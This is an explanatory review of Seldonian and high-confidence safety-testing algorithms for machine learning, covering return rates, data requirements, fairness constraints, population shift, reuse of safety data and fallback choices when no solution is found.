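In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) aim for a guarantee about the true reward, which their algorithm never observes. The algorithm, POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), starts from a data set of preferences and an initial policy that the user chooses. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ.

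Comparing the new policy with an existing one avoids the problem that rewards have no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to every reward shifts both policies' averages equally and leaves their difference unchanged. HC-RLHF could do this by subtracting the cost of the starting model's response to each test prompt from the cost of the candidate's response. The user would then set the threshold as a required reduction in cost.

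Showing that people usually prefer the new policy also doesn't guarantee that its average reward is higher. Suppose a new policy's reward is 0.5 higher than the old one's in 90% of cases and 8 lower in the other 10%. Under the formula the cost model uses for comparisons, people would prefer the new policy about 56% of the time, although its average reward is 0.35 lower. The GPT-4o-mini win rates have the same limitation. An algorithm that infers average reward from preferences needs an assumption about how people's choices reflect the size of a difference in reward, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

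Tse and colleagues support POSTPI with a theoretical analysis and experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They report that it reliably provided the guarantee in these experiments. An algorithm that always kept the initial policy would also provide the guarantee, so this result doesn't show how often POSTPI finds an improvement. The robot tasks also differ greatly from language models, where a policy chooses among far more possible responses and the true reward isn't available to check the result.

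## How often a solution is returned, and how much data that takes

Researchers measure return rates by running the whole algorithm on many data sets of the same size, drawn from one large population. They check each returned solution against the rest of that population. They repeat this at several sizes to see how much data the algorithm needs.

The table shows results from the *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues, the RobinHood paper by Metevier and colleagues, and *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), which covers populations that change after training. All the experiments from the first two papers used δ = 0.05.

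| Study | Task and limit | Bound | Data and trials | Return rate | Unsafe returns | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Synthetic applicants, gap of at most 0.1 | Hoeffding | 300,000 people, 200 trials | Just over half | None | Squared error above 0.9, against 0.67 with no limit |
| Thomas and colleagues | Same | t | 10,000 people, 200 trials | Just over half | Under 5% | Same |
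| Thomas and colleagues | Student grades, gap of at most 0.05 | t | 43,303 overlapping runs | 100% | Measured gap of 0.03 | Slightly higher squared error |
| Thomas and colleagues | Grade average of 3.0 or more, five fairness limits | Hoeffding or t | 250 trials at each data size | Low on some small data sets, high on large ones | Under 5% | Similar to other methods on large data sets |
| Thomas and colleagues | Simulated insulin doses, no rise in low blood sugar | t, 27 candidates | About 180 days, 200 trials | 100% | None | Better than the initial policy |
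| Metevier and colleagues | Simulated loans, 80% rule | t or Hoeffding | 200–400 applicants, 50 trials | Solutions returned once there was enough data | Within 5% | Competitive with other methods |
| Giguere and colleagues | Census incomes and student grades, after a population change | t | Resampled from up to 48,842 people | NSF rare | Within the guarantee | No loss of accuracy with enough data |

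The data requirements range from 180 days of records to 300,000 people. Most of the difference comes from the task, the limit and the type of bound, so the figures are little help in judging which search is best.

### Predicting grades with yes-or-no labels

On the synthetic applicants, Hoeffding's bound needed about thirty times as much data as the t bound. The difference is much smaller for classification. For example, a test might require that two groups of equal size differ by at most 0.15 in their rates of positive predictions, and compute a 97.5% interval for each rate. If both rates are about one half and the measured gap is exactly zero, the t version needs about 450 people in the safety data to pass, and the Hoeffding version about 780.

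The two bounds are closer here because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can be as large as half its range. In the applicant example, the standard deviation was only about a seventeenth of the range.

Thomas and colleagues used the limit of 0.15 for demographic parity, which compares the groups' rates of positive predictions. They allowed a difference of 0.2 in false positive rates or in false negative rates, and a total of 0.35 when they constrained both. These limits are fairly loose. A limit of 0.05 on the gap in positive predictions would require nine times as much safety data as a limit of 0.15 does, or about 4,000 people for the t version.

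Thomas and colleagues also ran standard classifiers and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. None of these can return NSF, so their return rate was always 100%. The standard classifiers were usually unfair at every data size. The two fairness methods often returned unfair classifiers when the data sets were small, even by the definitions of fairness they were designed to enforce. The Seldonian versions returned unfair classifiers less than 5% of the time at every data size, but on small data sets they sometimes had low return rates and low accuracy.

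### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The insulin experiment used the least data of any in the table. It concerns a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

CF and CR are two numbers that a doctor sets for each patient. If a patient's blood sugar is 180, the target is 108, the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF = 12 and CR = 10, then the insulin dose is (180 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 6 + 6 = 12 units. A smaller CR gives a larger dose, and too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low.

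Thomas and colleagues simulated one adult with software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The doctor suggests a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. Each day the calculator draws a random pair from these ranges and records that day's blood sugar. The algorithm can then replace the full range with one of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of its area. A smaller range counts as safe if it doesn't cause worse low blood sugar than the full range. Among the ranges that pass, the algorithm picks the one with the best estimated overall control of blood sugar.

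This is the algorithm mentioned earlier that tests a short, fixed list on all the data instead of splitting the data. It uses 28 bounds, including the one for the current range, and each has an allowance of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

The estimates are much less noisy here than in the earlier policy examples. The algorithm chooses CR and CF once a day, so it doesn't have to multiply weights over a long series of decisions. Both the full range and the smaller ones are uniform, and in the printed formula the remaining weights cancel. The estimate for a candidate is then just the average over the days whose pair happened to fall inside its range. (Thomas and colleagues also used a model of a similar patient to reduce the noise, and report slightly weaker results without it.)

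After 75 days, each candidate has only about 19 days of its own data. If daily results varied equally for every range, a candidate would have to beat the full range by about 1.1 standard deviations to pass after 75 days, and by about 0.7 after 180 days. Good candidates probably needed less, because the measure of low blood sugar stays close to zero on days when blood sugar hardly drops.

The algorithm first returned solutions with about one month of data, returned them frequently from about 75 days, and always returned one with roughly 180 days. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues gives the amount of data needed as three to six months, and the *Science* version gives it as one to five. However, the *Science* supplement describes five months as roughly 180 days, which is closer to six months.

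The Seldonian algorithm did not make low blood sugar worse in any of the 200 trials at each data size. With 95% confidence, the true rate at which it returns unsafe solutions is below 1.5% at any one size. An algorithm that skipped the safety test and chose the range with the best estimate often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data. It became safe in about 95% of trials with around 75 days of data, which is also when the Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently, so the safety test caused little delay.

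The problem was favourable, though, because the doctor's range included values of CR near 8.5, which cause frequent low blood sugar in this patient, and values near 10, which are almost ideal. If the doctor had started with a good range, there would have been less to improve, and the algorithm would have returned NSF more often. The method also depends on varying the doses from day to day, so the patient receives some of the dangerous settings while the data accumulate.

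The experiment shows that a short, sensible list of candidates can work with very little data when some of them are much better than the current policy. It does not test a data-driven search, because the candidates came from automatically tiling the doctor's range.

### RobinHood on tutoring, loans and reoffending

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on three problems and report that it found fair policies in each, with performance competitive with other algorithms.

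For the tutoring problem, the researchers taught 2,581 people an invented mathematical operation and asked them ten questions about it. One of the three tutorials explained the operation properly to men but gave women a wrong definition. The researchers reweighted the data to represent a population that was 80% men. A policy could therefore do well on average by choosing a tutorial that failed most women, so the problem tests what happens when reward and fairness conflict.

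The loan problem used German credit records. In one experiment, the approval rates of men and women could differ by at most 0.23. This limit was mild, since the other algorithms soon returned fair policies without any safety test. RobinHood also returned solutions from training sets of 90 to 400 applicants.

These data sets are very small for such a test. RobinHood uses 60% of its training data as safety data, so with 400 applicants, the test uses 240. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound would add at least 0.248 to the measured gap, even if half of the applicants were women. That alone exceeds the limit of 0.23, so any solutions that passed in this setting must have passed with the t bound.

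The t bound is narrower, but it favors policies that treat nearly all applicants alike. With 120 men and 120 women in the safety data and approval rates around 70%, it adds about 0.17 to the gap. The search doubles this to 0.33, so it predicts that every such policy will fail. It predicts a pass only for policies that approve at least 89% of applicants or at most 11%, because the standard deviation shrinks as decisions become more uniform. A policy that approves everyone has no gap and no variation, so it passes with any amount of data.

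A high return rate on a small data set may therefore mean that the search has found a nearly constant policy. Such a policy might be acceptable for loans, since most people repay, but it would be useless for a tumour classifier. A return rate means little unless the study also reports how well the returned solutions perform.

### Why NSF should disappear with enough data

Metevier and colleagues also prove a consistency theorem for RobinHood. If some solution is safe by a fixed margin, the probability of NSF goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. Besides this margin, the theorem assumes that:

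- the estimates of reward converge to the true reward;
- the confidence intervals shrink to the true values of the averages they bound;
- g changes continuously with these averages;
- the score that the search maximises changes smoothly with the solution, except at a limited set of boundaries.

For simplicity, assume there is only one constraint. Let θ* be the solution that is safe by a fixed margin, and let ξ be a positive number smaller than that margin. The proof has four steps.

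1. As the data grow, the forecast bound Û(θ) approaches the true g(θ) for each solution θ.
2. The forecast for θ* eventually becomes a pass, so its score approaches its true reward.
3. Any solution with g above −ξ/2 eventually counts as a forecast fail and scores no better than the barrier. The barrier is lower than the reward of θ*, so the search stops choosing such solutions.
4. The candidate is then safe by at least ξ/2. The test's own bound approaches its true g, which is below zero, so the candidate passes.

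The third step works only if the search requires the forecast bound to be at least a fixed amount below zero, such as Û ≤ −ξ. If it accepted any bound at or below zero, a solution with g = −ξ/4 would eventually be forecast to pass, and the search could choose solutions ever closer to the limit as the data grew. In the simple calculation used earlier, solutions from this search, with a doubled width and RobinHood's 40/60 split, would pass about 85% of the time, however much data it had.

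The small fixed amount, ξ, removes this ceiling, but the return rate rises slowly as the data set grows. With a standard deviation of 1 and ξ = 0.01, the same calculation gives a return rate of 88% with 1,000 records, 94% with 10,000 and 99.5% with 100,000. At realistic sizes, the return rate depends mostly on the normal doubled width, and ξ matters only when the data set is very large.

Another difficulty is that a search usually has infinitely many solutions to choose from. Each solution's forecast may become accurate as the data grows, yet at every data size some solution's forecast may still be badly wrong. The proof therefore covers the solutions with a grid of points. Nearby solutions have similar scores, so if the scores at the grid points are accurate, all the others are nearly accurate too.

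This argument works when a finite grid is enough, for example with a fixed number of parameters that each have a limited range. The printed proof also allows an infinite grid if its points can be listed one after another, but that condition is too weak. For example, each policy might consist of an unsafe rule and a finite list of exceptions for narrow ranges of applicants. For any candidate data, some list of exceptions covers almost exactly the applicants in it. The policy with that list performs very well on the candidate data but is unsafe for nearly everyone else. With more data, the search only finds a longer list. The theorem therefore offers much more reassurance for fitting a line than for training a model that can memorise its data.

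Even where the proof holds, it doesn't give the return rate for a particular data set. It shows that the forecasts eventually become accurate, but not how much data that takes. Both depend on how safe the best solutions are, how noisy the estimates are and how many solutions the search can choose among, and the theorem doesn't quantify any of these factors.

The size of the margin alone can greatly change how much data is needed. With a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.05, a candidate with g = −0.1 needs about 1,100 safety records for a 95% chance of passing. With g = −0.01 it needs about 108,000, and with g = −0.001 about 10.8 million. The theorem covers all three cases equally. A bound for finite data would need these quantities as inputs, as Wang and Ahmed's does, and would probably overestimate how much data the algorithm needs.

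### When the population changes after training

The theorem and the ordinary safety test both assume that the solution will be used on the same population that produced the data. Giguere and colleagues weaken this assumption in a family of algorithms called Shifty. They allow the proportions of some demographic groups to change after training, but still assume that everything else stays the same within each group.

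If the user knows the new proportions, the test can reweight the safety data to match them. For example, if a group makes up 20% of the relevant records and will make up 60% after deployment, each of its records gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every other record gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The t bound on the weighted average is an approximate bound on g in the new population.

More often the user knows only a range for each proportion. Shifty then computes the bound for the least favourable combination of proportions within those ranges and returns the solution only if that bound is at most zero. It searches for this combination with a numerical optimiser, so the guarantee also depends on the optimiser finding the bound's true maximum or a value very close to it.

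Giguere and colleagues give the example of a constraint that a classifier's false positive rate for women must be at most 20%. Suppose a candidate has a rate of 10% in one racial group and 22% in another, which currently makes up 20% of the women counted in this rate. The table shows roughly how many safety records of such women are needed for the candidate to have a 95% chance of passing the t test at δ = 0.05.

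| Highest possible share of the second group | Worst false positive rate | Safety records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 12.4% | 200 |
| 40% | 14.8% | 800 |
| 60% | 17.2% | 5,300 |
| 80% | 19.6% | 450,000 |

The candidate is safe in every row, but its margin shrinks as the range widens, and the larger weights also add noise. If the second group could make up 90% of the women, the candidate would be unsafe and should not pass the test with any amount of data. A user who enters a very wide range to be careful may therefore rule out every useful solution. A search that takes the range into account can find a classifier with similar error rates in both groups, since changes in the groups' proportions then hardly matter.

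Shifty's search does take the range into account. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty equal to the forecast violation:

error + max(0, Û)

This has no barrier between predicted passes and predicted fails. The search will accept an extra forecast violation of 0.01 whenever that reduces the error by more than 0.01, so it can settle on a candidate that it expects to fail. The printed forecast also uses the number of candidate records instead of the number of safety records. If the candidate part is smaller, this widens the interval and gives some protection. (The error term is meant to be the worst case over the possible populations, but the printed formula takes the smallest value instead of the largest.)

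Giguere and colleagues tested the t version on US census records, using them to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifier had to be fair by race while the proportions of men and women changed. They also tested it on the Brazilian student records, where it had to be fair by sex while the racial proportions changed. After these changes, ordinary Seldonian algorithms and the other fairness methods sometimes broke their guarantees, but Shifty's classifiers did not. They report that NSF was rare and that, with enough data, Shifty's census classifiers were as accurate as those from methods with no fairness guarantee.

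Giguere's 2021 thesis reports less favourable results. For the 80% rule on the student data, the guarantees that allow for a population change required more data and reduced accuracy. For demographic parity, the t version needed about as much data as an ordinary Seldonian algorithm. The thesis also develops guarantees against more general changes in the data, and these too required more data and reduced accuracy under the 80% rule. Stricter guarantees therefore usually require more data or reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the constraint.

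### When the effects take years to appear

A decision can look fair when it is made and still do harm later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that uses a classifier to predict who will repay a loan. The bank wants to be confident that a new classifier won't reduce the later savings of a disadvantaged group. The paper's algorithm, ELF, needs records of what happened to people after the old classifier's predictions, but it doesn't need a model of how predictions affect savings.

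ELF estimates the new classifier's effects by importance sampling. This takes more data than testing a constraint on the predictions themselves, because the test can compute the predictions directly for everyone. Suppose savings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the old classifier chose each label half the time and the new one always picks a definite label, half the records get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. The standard deviation of the weighted savings is about 0.66, so the test needs nearly five times as many records for the same precision. If the constraint concerns a group that makes up a fifth of the bank's clients, the number of records needed rises by another factor of five.

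The old classifier's predictions must also have been partly random. If it always gave the same prediction for the same kind of applicant, the records can't show what would have happened after a different prediction. Few banks are likely to have randomised their predictions.

In one example, Weber and colleagues set the required level of savings to the group's average in the historical data. That average is uncertain, but the test treats it as a known number. If the bank wants a guarantee relative to the old classifier's true effect, it should also compute a bound on the old average, as the insulin algorithm does.

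Waiting for more data doesn't always help. If the bank measures savings two years after each loan, its newest complete records are two years old, and a larger data set must include still older ones. Weber and colleagues warn that the world may change in the meantime, which would invalidate the guarantee. They varied the amount of data and the strength of the delayed effect in their experiments, and report that ELF limited long-term unfairness.

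### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who designed the methods. Thomas and Brun co-wrote all four main papers, and several of their co-authors appear on more than one. The same researchers chose the tasks, the limits and the competing algorithms. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the experiments include failures at small data sizes. Cho and colleagues designed CSPI, so any bias in their comparison of it with the 2015 algorithm would probably favor CSPI.

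The regression experiment, the classification experiment and both studies of population change also use the same student records from one Brazilian university. Within each experiment, the trials resample one fixed population, so a high return rate shows that the algorithm works reliably on that population but is weaker evidence about others.

Some experiments ran too few trials to check the guarantee. If an algorithm returns no unsafe solution in 50 trials, its true unsafe-return rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, so RobinHood's loan experiments can't confirm a rate below 5%. The 250 trials in the classification experiment are enough, since zero failures would put the rate below 1.2%.

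Return rates measured in a few hundred trials or fewer are imprecise. Near a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 trials and about 6 with 250. To distinguish reliably between return rates of 75% and 80%, a study would need about 1,100 independent trials for each method. It could use fewer if it ran both methods on the same data sets.

The bigger gap is that few studies change the search while keeping the test the same. One comparison comes close, between RobinHood and a competitor that uses the same kind of score but omits the inflated intervals, the data split and the safety test. Because the competitor omits all three, the comparison shows the value of the whole procedure but not of any one part.

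Two comparisons described earlier are cleaner. The penalty in the regression search had no visible effect on the return rate, and cross-validation on Mountain Car had an effect of uncertain size. There is no such comparison for HC-RLHF.

A better experiment would draw a few thousand data sets from a known population, fix the split and the safety test, and run searches with inflation factors of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 on each data set. Since the researchers would know the true g of every candidate, they could also count how many rejected candidates were safe. This count would help distinguish a search that proposes unsafe candidates from one that proposes safe candidates with too little margin. The two problems need different remedies, and the return rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

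There is also little evidence for large models. *Tutorial E* and most of the experiments above use linear models or short lists of policies. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's black-box search is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data sets. The gradient methods in the Seldonian Toolkit should scale better, but the search can overfit more easily with larger models. Return rates measured on simple models may therefore be too optimistic for large ones, even with the same amount of data per constraint.

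## What to do when no solution is returned

No Solution Found (NSF) can mean that no solution meets the constraint, that there is too little data, or that a good candidate failed the safety test by chance. UMass Amherst lists reporting the reason as an open problem. The Seldonian Toolkit reports only NSF and that the candidate failed. The user therefore has to find the cause, preferably from the candidate data alone, because examining the safety data closely makes that data unfit for another test.

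### If no candidate was predicted to pass

The search's final score shows whether it found a candidate solution predicted to pass the safety test. In UMass Amherst's code, a score below −100,000 normally means that it didn't. The Seldonian Toolkit's `seldonian.seldonian_algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm` page describes an option to save a log of the search, which also helps show whether it found one.

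If the search found no solution predicted to pass, the user can rerun it on the candidate data to minimise measured g, ignoring performance. If the minimum is more than two standard errors above zero, the constraint is probably infeasible. Comparing many solutions doesn't weaken this conclusion, because if a safe solution existed, its estimate would be at least as high as the minimum, and a safe solution's estimate is that far above zero only about 2% of the time. This assumes that the optimiser found the true minimum.

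In the earlier example where the company wanted both similar mean predictions and similar mean errors, the lowest measured g would be about 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.03, and no amount of data would bring it below zero. A minimum below zero is weaker evidence that a safe solution exists, because the measured value may be low by luck.

If the minimum is well below zero but the forecast bound is above zero, the company needs more data. With 5,000 applicants, a line with no measured gap has ĝ_c = −0.1, but the doubled half-width is 0.124, so the forecast bound is 0.024. The doubled half-width shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes (0.124/0.1)² ≈ 1.5 times as many applicants.

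The inflation factor is also partly responsible here, since the half-width would be only 0.062 without doubling. But lowering the factor would rarely help, because when every forecast is a fail, the search already proposes the solution that looks safest. The exceptions are a program that stops without running the test and a ratio whose forecast bound is infinite.

### If a predicted pass failed

To check for selection bias, the user can divide the candidate data into five parts, run the search on four and measure g on the fifth, repeating this for each part. If the held-out estimates are much higher than the search's own, the search is picking candidates whose estimates are low by chance. In the earlier case of a hundred equally safe candidates with independent errors, the search's estimate was −0.104, while held-out estimates would average close to zero. With 667 candidate records, the held-out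 average has a standard error of about 0.04, so this check detects only large biases.

The two data sets are likely to differ if the data were split in file order. To check for this, the user can compare the candidate's measured g on the oldest and newest candidate records. If the search used a smooth substitute for the test's measure, the user can compute both on the candidate data to see whether they disagree.

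If neither check finds a problem, the failure was probably due to chance, which is common even when everything works. In UMass Amherst's tutorial *Plotting*, the algorithm fits a line whose mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. Over 1,000 trials at each data size, up to 65,536 points, the return rate rose and then levelled off around 80%. About one run in five therefore returns no solution although good ones exist, and more data doesn't help. The simple formula for a search that stops at its limit gives a similar rate, 79%, for this δ, an inflation factor of 2 and a 40/60 data split. By the same formula, an inflation factor of 3 would raise the rate to about 95%.

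| Symptom on the candidate data | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest measured g is clearly above zero | Infeasible constraint | Relax the constraint or use a different kind of model |
| Lowest measured g is below zero, but the forecast is a fail even without inflation | Too little data | Collect more data or use a tighter bound |
| The forecast is a pass only without inflation | Too little data for this factor | Test the safest-looking candidate anyway |
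| Forecast pass, but g is much higher on held-out parts | Selection bias | Limit the search or give it more data |
| Forecast pass, but g changes with the age of the records or with the measure | Mismatch | Split at random and use the same measure in both steps |
| Forecast pass, and the held-out parts agree | Chance | Raise the inflation factor and test on new data |

### Trying again with new data

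Rerunning the algorithm until something passes breaks the guarantee, even with entirely new data each time. Each attempt can return an unsafe solution with probability up to δ. Over five attempts at δ = 0.05, the probability that one of them returns an unsafe solution can be as high as 25%, or 23% if the attempts are independent. The risk is that high only if every candidate is barely unsafe, but the guarantee is supposed to cover that case.

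Testing each of the five attempts at 0.01 brings the total back to 0.05. The normal quantile rises from 1.645 to 2.326, so the interval is 41% wider, and each test needs twice as much data for the same precision. If the user doesn't know how many attempts there will be, the levels can be 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, halving each time. Their sum never exceeds 0.05, but the fifth test must then use a level of about 0.0016.

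A user who has decided not to test on the old safety data again can add them to the candidate data for the next search and examine them freely to find out what went wrong.

### Trying again with the same safety data

Reusing the safety data adds another problem. The result of the first test influences the choice of the next candidate, so that candidate is no longer independent of the data used to test it.

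*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows that reusing the test data can still be valid if the user fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance, tests each candidate at δ divided by that number, sees only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. The user then proposes each new candidate having learned from the test only that every earlier one failed, so the whole list could have been written down before the first test. The procedure is therefore equivalent to testing a fixed list of candidates in one run.

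The user has to plan for a second attempt before running the first test. If the first test used the full 0.05 allowed chance of passing an unsafe solution, a second test at 0.01 on the same data raises the total chance to as much as 0.06.

The actual value of the bound must stay hidden from the user, because it shows which changes to make. Suppose 1,000 records contain a hundred inputs, all unrelated to the outcome. Each measured correlation is typically about 0.025, positive or negative. A user who sees these numbers can add up the inputs, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, to get a score whose measured correlation is about 0.25. That is eight standard errors from zero, although the true correlation is zero. A Bonferroni correction for 101 tests requires only about 3.3 standard errors, so it doesn't catch the error.

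*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that releases a little more information. It compares an estimate from the training data with one from the held-out data, then reports only that they agree or, if they differ, releases the held-out estimate with added noise. UMass Amherst suggests adapting this idea to Seldonian algorithms, or using confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid however often the user checks them as data arrive.

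Methods that add noise may be impractical for small data sets. They can need prohibitively large test sets, according to *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022). The paper, whose authors include researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, studies developers who keep updating a medical model and testing it on the same data.

In one simulation, the original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer who was trying to overfit tested 50 changes on 100 records, each at the 10% level, and saw only whether each one passed. In 75% of 400 runs, the procedure approved at least one worse model. By the end, it indicated that AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, had improved by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

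This developer continued after each approval, so there were many possible histories of passes and failures. With 15 tests there are 32,767 possible candidates to correct for, compared with 15 if the developer stops at the first pass. Feng and colleagues make the correction less strict by passing the unused allowance of each approved change on to later tests, and by accounting for the similarity between models. In a simulation with 800 test records and 15 attempts, an average of two useful updates were approved with the standard correction and 5.5 with their best method. That method requires the developer to specify a plan for the updates in advance.

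A series of approvals can also lower quality gradually. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) considers tests that allow an update to be slightly worse than the model it replaces. If each of ten updates may be 0.01 worse than the model before it, the total loss can reach 0.1 even with no false approvals.

### Daedalus and Daedalus2

Thomas and colleagues built a repeated version of their 2015 policy algorithm, called Daedalus. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial one. In each round it does the following:

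1. Run the policy on the list with the best estimated performance to collect new trajectories.
2. Put a fifth of them in the candidate data and the rest in the safety data.
3. Search for a candidate and test it.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and discard all the safety data.

After no solution is returned, Daedalus keeps the safety data and adds to them. The next test is still valid, for the reason Nakkiran and Błasiok give: the next candidate depends on the safety data only through the fact that earlier candidates failed.

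The guarantee applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy is at most kδ. The copy of the paper on the University of Massachusetts website prints this bound as 2δ, which is correct only for up to two rounds. With δ = 0.05 and five rounds, 2δ is 10%, but five barely unsafe candidates with independent errors would lead to at least one false acceptance about 23% of the time. At 20 rounds, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk, so an overall guarantee requires a stricter test in each round.

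Daedalus2 never discards the safety data. These data help decide which policy to accept, and that policy then generates new candidate data. The next candidate is chosen partly from the new data, so it is not independent of the old safety data used to test it. With the concentration bound, the strict guarantee therefore holds only until the policy first changes.

Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2 because they expect this influence to be small and the growing safety set is a large advantage. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car and the t or bootstrap bound, a single run of the batch algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Part of the improvement comes from collecting data with better policies. The error rates below 0.6% reported earlier support their choice on these problems, but bounds that never or rarely fail on skewed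 data may have hidden some of the harm from reuse.

### Choosing a fallback

The default is to keep the baseline, as in the insulin experiment by Thomas and colleagues. This is safe by definition if the constraint only requires the new policy to be no worse than the baseline. If the constraint sets an absolute limit, the baseline may violate it too, and an NSF result doesn't show whether it does. The user can test the baseline on all the data, without a split, as long as those data weren't used to build it.

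A baseline that was safe a year ago may also have become unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite programs for checking whether a request is authorised. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while returning to the original program made them all safe. This result was almost guaranteed because the original program was known to be correct, but it shows why keeping the current version is a poor rule when that version has failed.

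In another experiment, the authorisation rules changed after the programs had passed their tests. In 22 of 48 histories, selecting programs by their old scores kept unsafe ones running even though the archive contained a correct alternative. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier version that passes the current tests, and pausing if none does.

Collecting more data is the best choice when the candidate data show a real but small margin. If more data would be expensive, methods that don't split the data, such as *SNPL*, are an alternative.

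The user can also relax the constraint, provided they report the new limit and explain why it is acceptable. Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.1 and the test's upper bound is 0.12. If only one candidate was tested, the user may decide that a gap of 0.12 is acceptable and use that candidate. The bound is still valid because it falls below the true gap in at most 5% of draws, whatever limit the user chooses afterwards.

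A user who is willing to raise δ from 0.05 to 0.1 after a failure has effectively been working with δ = 0.1 from the start. Trying several definitions of fairness until a solution passes under one of them is also repeated testing and needs a correction.

### Moving partway towards a better model

*Conformal Policy Control* offers a fallback between the baseline and the new policy. It needs a safe policy π₀, an optimised policy π, and the probability that each gives to any action. It then limits how much more likely an action can become:

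π_β(a|x) is proportional to min( π(a|x), β π₀(a|x) )

Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C. Only C causes violations, and it does so 30% of the time. The safe policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| β | A | B | C | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less (safe policy) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3% |
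| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 or more (optimised policy) | 10% | 10% | 80% | 24% |

To sample from π_β, the system draws an action from π and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), drawing again if it rejects. With β = 2, it always accepts A and B, and when it draws C, it accepts it a quarter of the time. Neither policy needs retraining, but repeated draws require extra computation.

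The method chooses β from records of earlier actions, which at first all come from the safe policy. Starting from the smallest β, it reweights the recorded losses to match π_β and checks that

Σ w_i ℓ_i + w_max B ≤ α

where ℓ_i is a recorded loss, α is the acceptable average loss and B is the largest possible loss. The weights, including w_max, add up to 1. The last term treats the next, unseen action as if it will have the worst possible loss. The method raises β until the check first fails, then uses the last value that passed. If none passes, it uses the safe policy, so it never returns NSF.

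The resulting guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.109. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

This expectation averages over data sets as well as over actions. Suppose a procedure produces a policy with no violations on 80% of data sets and one with a 50% violation rate on the other 20%. Its expected rate is 10%, so it satisfies α = 0.1. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 could not do this, because it can return an unsafe policy on at most 5% of data sets. Ignoring the ε term, a user could get a comparable guarantee by setting α = 0.005, because an average of 0.005 allows at most a 5% chance of a rate above 0.1. That would usually keep the policy very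 close to the baseline. Another option is to test the policies in order of increasing β on fresh safety data, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.

The paper reports three main experiments:

- **Medical answers.** A related method from the same paper removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including *Learn then Test*. Part of this advantage comes from the weaker guarantee, since *Learn then Test* controls the risk with high probability.
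- **Choosing training data.** On three data sets, the method kept violations at the target of 20% while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biological design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better final results than no control because fewer trials were wasted.

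An α above 0.6 is far too loose for most safety constraints. An infeasible sequence in a simulation only wastes a trial, so the last experiment shows that the limit works but not that it would be useful at a level such as 1%.

### When no baseline is safe

*Conformal Policy Control* requires a starting policy whose risk is at most α. If the only available policy violates the constraint 8% of the time, the user can set α = 0.08, but the method then guarantees only that the new policy is about as safe as the original.

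If no solution passes the test of an absolute limit, one may still pass a relative constraint, which compares it with the current solution. UMass Amherst describes a version in which the user labels each outcome as undesirable or not, and g is the new solution's rate of undesirable outcomes minus the current one's. Suppose the current treatment harms 8% of patients, the limit is 5% and the best candidate harms 5.5%. The candidate should fail the absolute test however much data there is. But if the 8% is well established, about 900 records of the candidate's outcomes give a 95% chance of showing that it is better. The user should then describe it as an improvement rather than as safe, because it still harms more than 5% of patients.

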